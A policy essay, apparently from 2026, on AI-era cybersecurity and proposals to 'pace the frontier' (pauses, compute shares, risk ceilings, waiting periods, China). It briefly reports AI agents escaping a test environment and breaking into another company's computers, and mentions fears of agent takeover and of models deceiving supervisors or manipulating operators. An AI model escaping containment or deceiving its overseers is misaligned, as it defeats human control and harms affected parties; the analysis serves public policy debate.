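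Writers who are optimistic about the long run still worry about the next few years. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts no permanent advantage for either side, because people can find and repair some flaws automatically but not others. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* expects defenders to win eventually, but warns that slow repairs and old systems will leave people vulnerable for a while. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank thinks attackers have the advantage for now and that many smaller organisations will go without repairs for years.

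A head start can therefore protect some people and not others. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do. A bank that installs repairs within a month is ready, but a small clinic that takes two years is exposed for 18 months. The clinic may even be in more danger once the bank acts, because attackers can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was. *The dual use gap* similarly objects that plans to defend "us" with AI don't cover everybody who needs defending.

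There are two ways to close the clinic's gap. AI companies and governments could keep comparable models away from attackers for another 18 months, or somebody could pay for the clinic to install repairs within six months. Both give the clinic the same protection, but the first requires restraint across the whole industry, including open-weight developers, while the second mostly requires money and technicians. Differential development and resilience are useful framings here because they draw attention to the second option, which people who argue only about the speed of AI can easily miss.

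The comparison with superintelligence is less encouraging. In the flaw-finding case, defenders have a tool that is as strong as the attacker's and does what they ask. Against a misaligned superintelligence, they may have to rely on AI systems with the same hidden faults. Formal verification helps partly, because a small, ordinary program can check a proof even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it. But a proof covers only the property that people thought to specify, and nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligence can't manipulate its operators or design a new disease.

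## Does "pacing" end the opposition?

The most prominent compromise of 2026 is *pacing*, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it. It seems to offer both camps what they most want, since safety advocates would gain time and accelerationists would keep getting stronger models. Its supporters agree that somebody should be able to slow AI down, but they disagree about when, for how long, who should decide and whether China has to take part.

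### How pacing became a proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI. That month its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the policies most safety advocates had asked for, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated research and loss of control. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into another company's computers.

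On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The 1,171 early signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. More than 1,300 people had signed by the time the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes faster innovation, assessed the statement.

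The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not specify a maximum pace, what would trigger a limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be. This vagueness probably helped them to agree, because they have very different futures in mind. Mowshowitz quotes two of them in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, sees something like a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Dean Ball, a critic of the call to prohibit superintelligence, wants only a temporary slowdown, to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". Both can support having a way to slow AI development and still disagree about how fast it should go.

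Some people read the statement as a call to stop. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, demanding that they pause AI development. He said their own scientists had called for "a pause button" and reminded them of their promises, such as OpenAI's in 2025 to halt development if a model's abilities became "critical" before strong safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had just applied that threshold to a model called Astra and locked it down, but had no interest in an extended pause.

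### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project had already imagined an international slowdown in its scenario *AI 2040*. About a week after the statement, its *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules that the American government could impose on American companies. It called the proposals tentative and suggested starting with the simplest.

That is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. Inspection would be easy because any training run would break the rule. But a company could prepare for the end of the pause by using its models to produce training data, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better.

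A more lasting rule would set minimum shares of compute. Companies would have to use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a company that had been using half its compute for capability research would then advance capabilities at about 45% of its former pace.

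A company could try to cheat on the customers' share of its chips by having a friendly outside firm use its models to produce training data, then buying the data back. The chips would seem to be serving a customer while they helped to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors working inside the company would check compliance with both rules, and the government would protect whistleblowers.

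The safety share is harder to enforce, because safety research and capability research can look the same from outside. The group would therefore check only that the company has published the work. A company that used these chips for capability research would pay for all of the research and then have to share the results with its competitors. This is a clever solution, but it has two drawbacks. Chinese companies can read the published results too, and a company that wants to protect its secrets may keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which makes those experiments less useful. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked.

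Instead of setting shares, the government could require companies to use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improves, the more this rule slows it down. If the usefulness of models for research doubles every nine months, researchers' tools would be half as good as the newest. If it doubles every three months, their tools would be only an eighth as good. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research much can accept this rule, because they would expect it to make little difference. The public would also get each new model before the company could use it to build the next one.

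Auditors checking this rule would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. A company might describe the work as ordinary product engineering, or as safety testing if the rule made an exception for that. It might also make an old model much more useful without any new training by continuing to improve the software around it.

The remaining option is to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming month would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a ceiling, such as 1%. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one caused a catastrophe within 17 months. The group notes that American regulators allow aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.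 Yet the group considers even a 1% ceiling very hard to meet while AI is improving rapidly.

This rule's great advantage over the others is that it rewards companies for being safe, not merely slow. A company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a design whose reasoning people can read, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive its supervisors. But the estimates are judgments, so companies would press the assessors to be lenient. Suppose one assessor puts the monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 3%. With equal weights, the average is 1.55% and the company has to stop. If the first assessor has 80% of the weight, the average is 0.68% and the company can continue. Whoever chooses the assessors and their weights would therefore largely decide how fast AI advances.

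In August the group thought the risk ceiling was probably the best system if the government could run it well. By December, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the group was arguing that this kind of pacing was not right for now. The rules that reward safety most directly would also be the easiest to cheat on, so a government in a hurry will probably have to start with cruder limits on compute.

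### Should governments wait for a threshold?

The IFP would slow AI research only if it crossed a danger threshold that experts had set in advance. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could reassign them to spreading AI more widely, for instance by serving more customers or building scientific tools such as AlphaFold, or to making further automation safer.

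This resembles the minimum compute shares, but accelerationists should find it easier to accept. It would do AI companies little harm if automated research proved safe, and would speed up the adoption of existing models if the research proved dangerous. IFP thinks that even "paced" AI might improve much faster than today's. It also warns that if nobody prepares a careful plan, frightened politicians may choose a worse one, such as a ban on new data centres.

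Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful in any case. For example, it wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. It also wants government and industry to build a data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips were doing. Neither measure would slow AI down, but both would help the government work out whether to do so.

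The threshold is hard to notice in time, since even Anthropic detected its own acceleration late, and outsiders have less information. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August, while METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, later found acceleration at that company. A government that relied on public tests might have reacted months late. Because using a threshold depends on having good information, IFP's demand for more transparency is the most urgent part of its plan.

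Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows" what pacing means. He distinguishes three kinds that people often confuse. *Input limits* restrict the resources companies put into AI development, for example by requiring minimum shares for customers and safety. *Safety gates* make companies meet a standard, such as a ceiling on risk, before they continue. *Speed limits* cap how much progress companies can make in a given time. Leicht thinks a lasting system would combine all three in sequence. Input limits are currently the most popular because they are easy to measure, but he considers them fairly easy to game.

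He also separates pacing from safety rules. A government could slow AI research to give hospitals, banks and lawmakers time to adapt, without telling companies how to make their models safe. Cyberdefenders still repairing the flaws that Mythos found, for example, would be better off if an open-weight model with the same skills arrived a year after Mythos instead of a month after. But extra time helps with loss of control only if somebody uses it to study the models. People who fear extinction will therefore want both pacing and safety rules, while people who mainly want society to adapt may be content with pacing alone.

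### Can an accelerationist support pacing?

In September the technology writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), a title that would have seemed contradictory in 2023. Rao adapts a saying popular with soldiers: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A company that rushes may have to stop and repair the damage, so a steadier pace could get it to the same place sooner.

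OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this idea some support. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set the company back by weeks to months. Suppose one company works 20% faster than its rival but loses ten weeks a year to accidents. In 52 weeks it does about as much as the rival does in 50, so it gains nothing by hurrying. If it loses only five weeks, it still does more than the rival. Companies know best how often their own projects fail, and most have still chosen to hurry, which suggests that they don't expect pacing to save more time than it takes.

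Leicht makes a political argument instead. He says techno-optimists should most fear a crackdown in which the government decides who may build or use AI at all, and that a moderate slowdown now might prevent one. This applies the argument about the backlash against nuclear power to a specific policy, and it too is a better argument for a rule covering every company than for voluntary restraint.

People who expect automated research to be extremely fast can most easily reconcile pacing with acceleration. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, predicts that once AI does all the research, improvements that recently took three to six months could come every day. If so, a rule that cut the pace by 90% would still let AI advance at least nine times as fast as it does now. This explains how Ball can support a slowdown and still expect faster progress than today's. It also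 means that he and Thomas may disagree as soon as a government proposes a specific limit on the pace.

Many accelerationists still object. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement and may not describe its opponents generously, says most of them expect much less from AI than the signatories do. They look forward to better chatbots, doctors and science, and see no reason to wait. The signatories mostly want these things too, but they fear something much stranger. If he is right, the two groups argue because they are imagining different technologies, and would often choose similar speeds if they expected the same one.

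Other opponents think that letting a few people decide how fast technology should advance is incompatible with a free society. Hammond replies that liberal societies began when people accepted a common authority to stop them from killing one another, and that no American law clearly forbids a company from letting AI improve itself without limit and releasing the result. He proposes an industry body with a narrow exemption from competition law, which could set standards, pay for independent tests and enforce delays. But an agreement among rivals to hold back their products is close to the cartel that Andreessen warned about, so the accelerationists' objection is strong here, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

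Some prominent figures have accepted part of the idea without calling it pacing. According to Leicht, Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Sacks, who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, wants companies to use more of their compute for good products. If every company did this, frontier research would slow down and existing AI would spread faster. Accelerationists who care mainly about adoption could welcome that result, but not those who want superintelligence as soon as possible.

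### How much time would Amodei's plan gain?

The support that attracted the most attention came from the head of the leading frontier company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were good enough to learn from, and he gave two reasons to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that had escaped from OpenAI's test could take over the entire internet.

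His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law makes some agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used the time well.

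At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly better model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. This is a milder form of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. Anthropic began with a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment.

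The AI Futures Project replied on 1 December. Lifland welcomed the waiting period but estimated that it would gain little time. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. A six-week delay to one large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

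These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, built by people who expect AI to improve itself quickly. Even if the estimates are too low by half, the 60-to-90-day wait would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Reaching his goal would require the agency to make the wait much longer or the government to hold back models that were not yet safe enough, which his principles would also permit.

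Lifland wants to go much further. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Both agree that AI is dangerous and that companies are moving too fast, so they disagree mainly about how quickly safety research can reduce the danger.

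| | Lifland | Amodei | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should AI research slow down? | Now, with a pause | Now, without a pause | When it crosses a threshold |
| For how long? | Probably many years | Ideally long enough to gain a year or two | Until further automation is safer |
| Who should decide? | Governments, ideally through an international agreement | Congress and a qualified agency | The US government, after careful analysis |
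| Must China agree? | Yes, to make the risk very small | No, but America should seek an agreement | No, but America should prepare for one |

The AI Futures Project's position has hardened. In August its members agreed that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI could fully automate software engineering, for which their median forecasts ranged from 2027 to 2030. They were divided on whether to start immediately, and some thought doing so would make little difference. Four months later, Lifland presented support for an immediate pause as the group's view.

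Some researchers think a single company should stop even if nobody else does. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, argued in August that the situation was so dangerous that the laboratories were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If continuing is likely enough to kill you, stopping is better whatever your rivals do, and your stopping also makes it easier for them to stop. Irving's argument fails if the danger comes mostly from the rivals, because a company that stops is then no safer and has lost its influence. The argument is much stronger for the leading company, which is the most likely to build the dangerous system first.

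### Who would hold the brake?

Many critics accept that AI is moving too fast but do not trust Amodei to slow it down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the competition. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls pacing a "moat", a barrier that protects an established business. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, thinks such critics look for hidden motives partly because the stated one is frightening. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that he knows some of the other signatories and believes they are sincere.

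Karpf's argument holds even if everyone involved is sincere. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. If an evaluator at an AI company publishes a worrying report, the company can carry on anyway. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei's second essay answers part of this criticism by calling for a law that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Lifland supports that power despite "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

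The Trump administration has preferred to let companies supervise themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised cooperation over regulation when the administration presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering making the framework binding. That would make independent audits harder to avoid, but companies could still race.

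June's export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that a government with the power to slow AI development could use it against a company it disliked for other reasons. This danger is one of the AI Futures Project's main arguments for limits on compute. If every company must keep 70% of its chips for customers, officials can't easily single one out, and anyone can see whether a company has broken the rule. A ceiling on estimated risk gives officials much more room for favouritism, because nobody can prove that a biased estimate is wrong.

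American states also want to regulate AI, and Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop them from going further than federal rules do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and agrees with it for frontier AI. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every regulation. Accelerationists who have spent two years trying to override state laws will find this very hard to accept, because a federal pacing law would appeal to them mainly as a way to replace 50 sets of rules with one.

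Control of Congress will also matter, and Democrats take over both houses in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, *AI*). But AI divides both parties, and a majority worried about jobs and electricity bills might prefer to restrict data centres. That would slow the spread of ordinary AI along with frontier research, the opposite of what IFP and most of the signatories want.

### Does China have to agree?

Opponents of a slowdown often say that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies stopped. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and algorithms, so an American slowdown would slow them too. The group also thinks that American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined government. If the companies raced to superhuman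 AI today, China might steal it almost immediately. A slower pace would give them time to protect it.

Parrack is more optimistic because of chips. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so he estimates that the American laboratory would move about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. It could then cut its research compute by about 70% and still keep up.

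The AI Futures Project's compute shares would cut it slightly more than that. If an American and a Chinese laboratory each start with half their chips in capability research, and the American one drops to the equivalent of a tenth, it will advance at about 84% of the Chinese pace. A six-month lead would then last about three years. This is probably too hopeful, since it assumes the Chinese laboratory never speeds up, and the AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone. China might also combine its chips in a single project. If five American companies divided all of America's compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as that project, and its speed advantage would fall to about 1.3 times.

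America can therefore probably accept a delay of several months without China's agreement, which is enough for Amodei's waiting period but far too short for the many years Lifland wants. An international agreement could extend the delay to years or even decades, but inspectors would have to look for secret data centres and check chips in a country that was trying to hide them. Unused chips would also build up during a long agreement, so AI might advance very suddenly if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this danger, a name that suggests how far its writers think governments would have to go.

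Amodei wants China to cooperate and to stay behind. He proposes that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. There is a case for each policy separately, because a longer American lead leaves more time for caution. But Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a speed limit that would preserve their rival's advantage, unless they fear losing control of AI more than they fear falling behind. They might also suspect that America would abandon the limit once it had fixed its own security. American companies also disagree about what to offer China. According to Parekh, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei over China and open models all year.

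The two governments can still start with something smaller. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP wants the two governments to use their existing talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. If China refuses to go further, even Lifland would have the United States resume AI development, as slowly as it could without losing. Parrack recommends much the same course, so an advocate of a pause and an advocate of a modest slowdown would then support similar policies and disagree mainly about how long to negotiate first.
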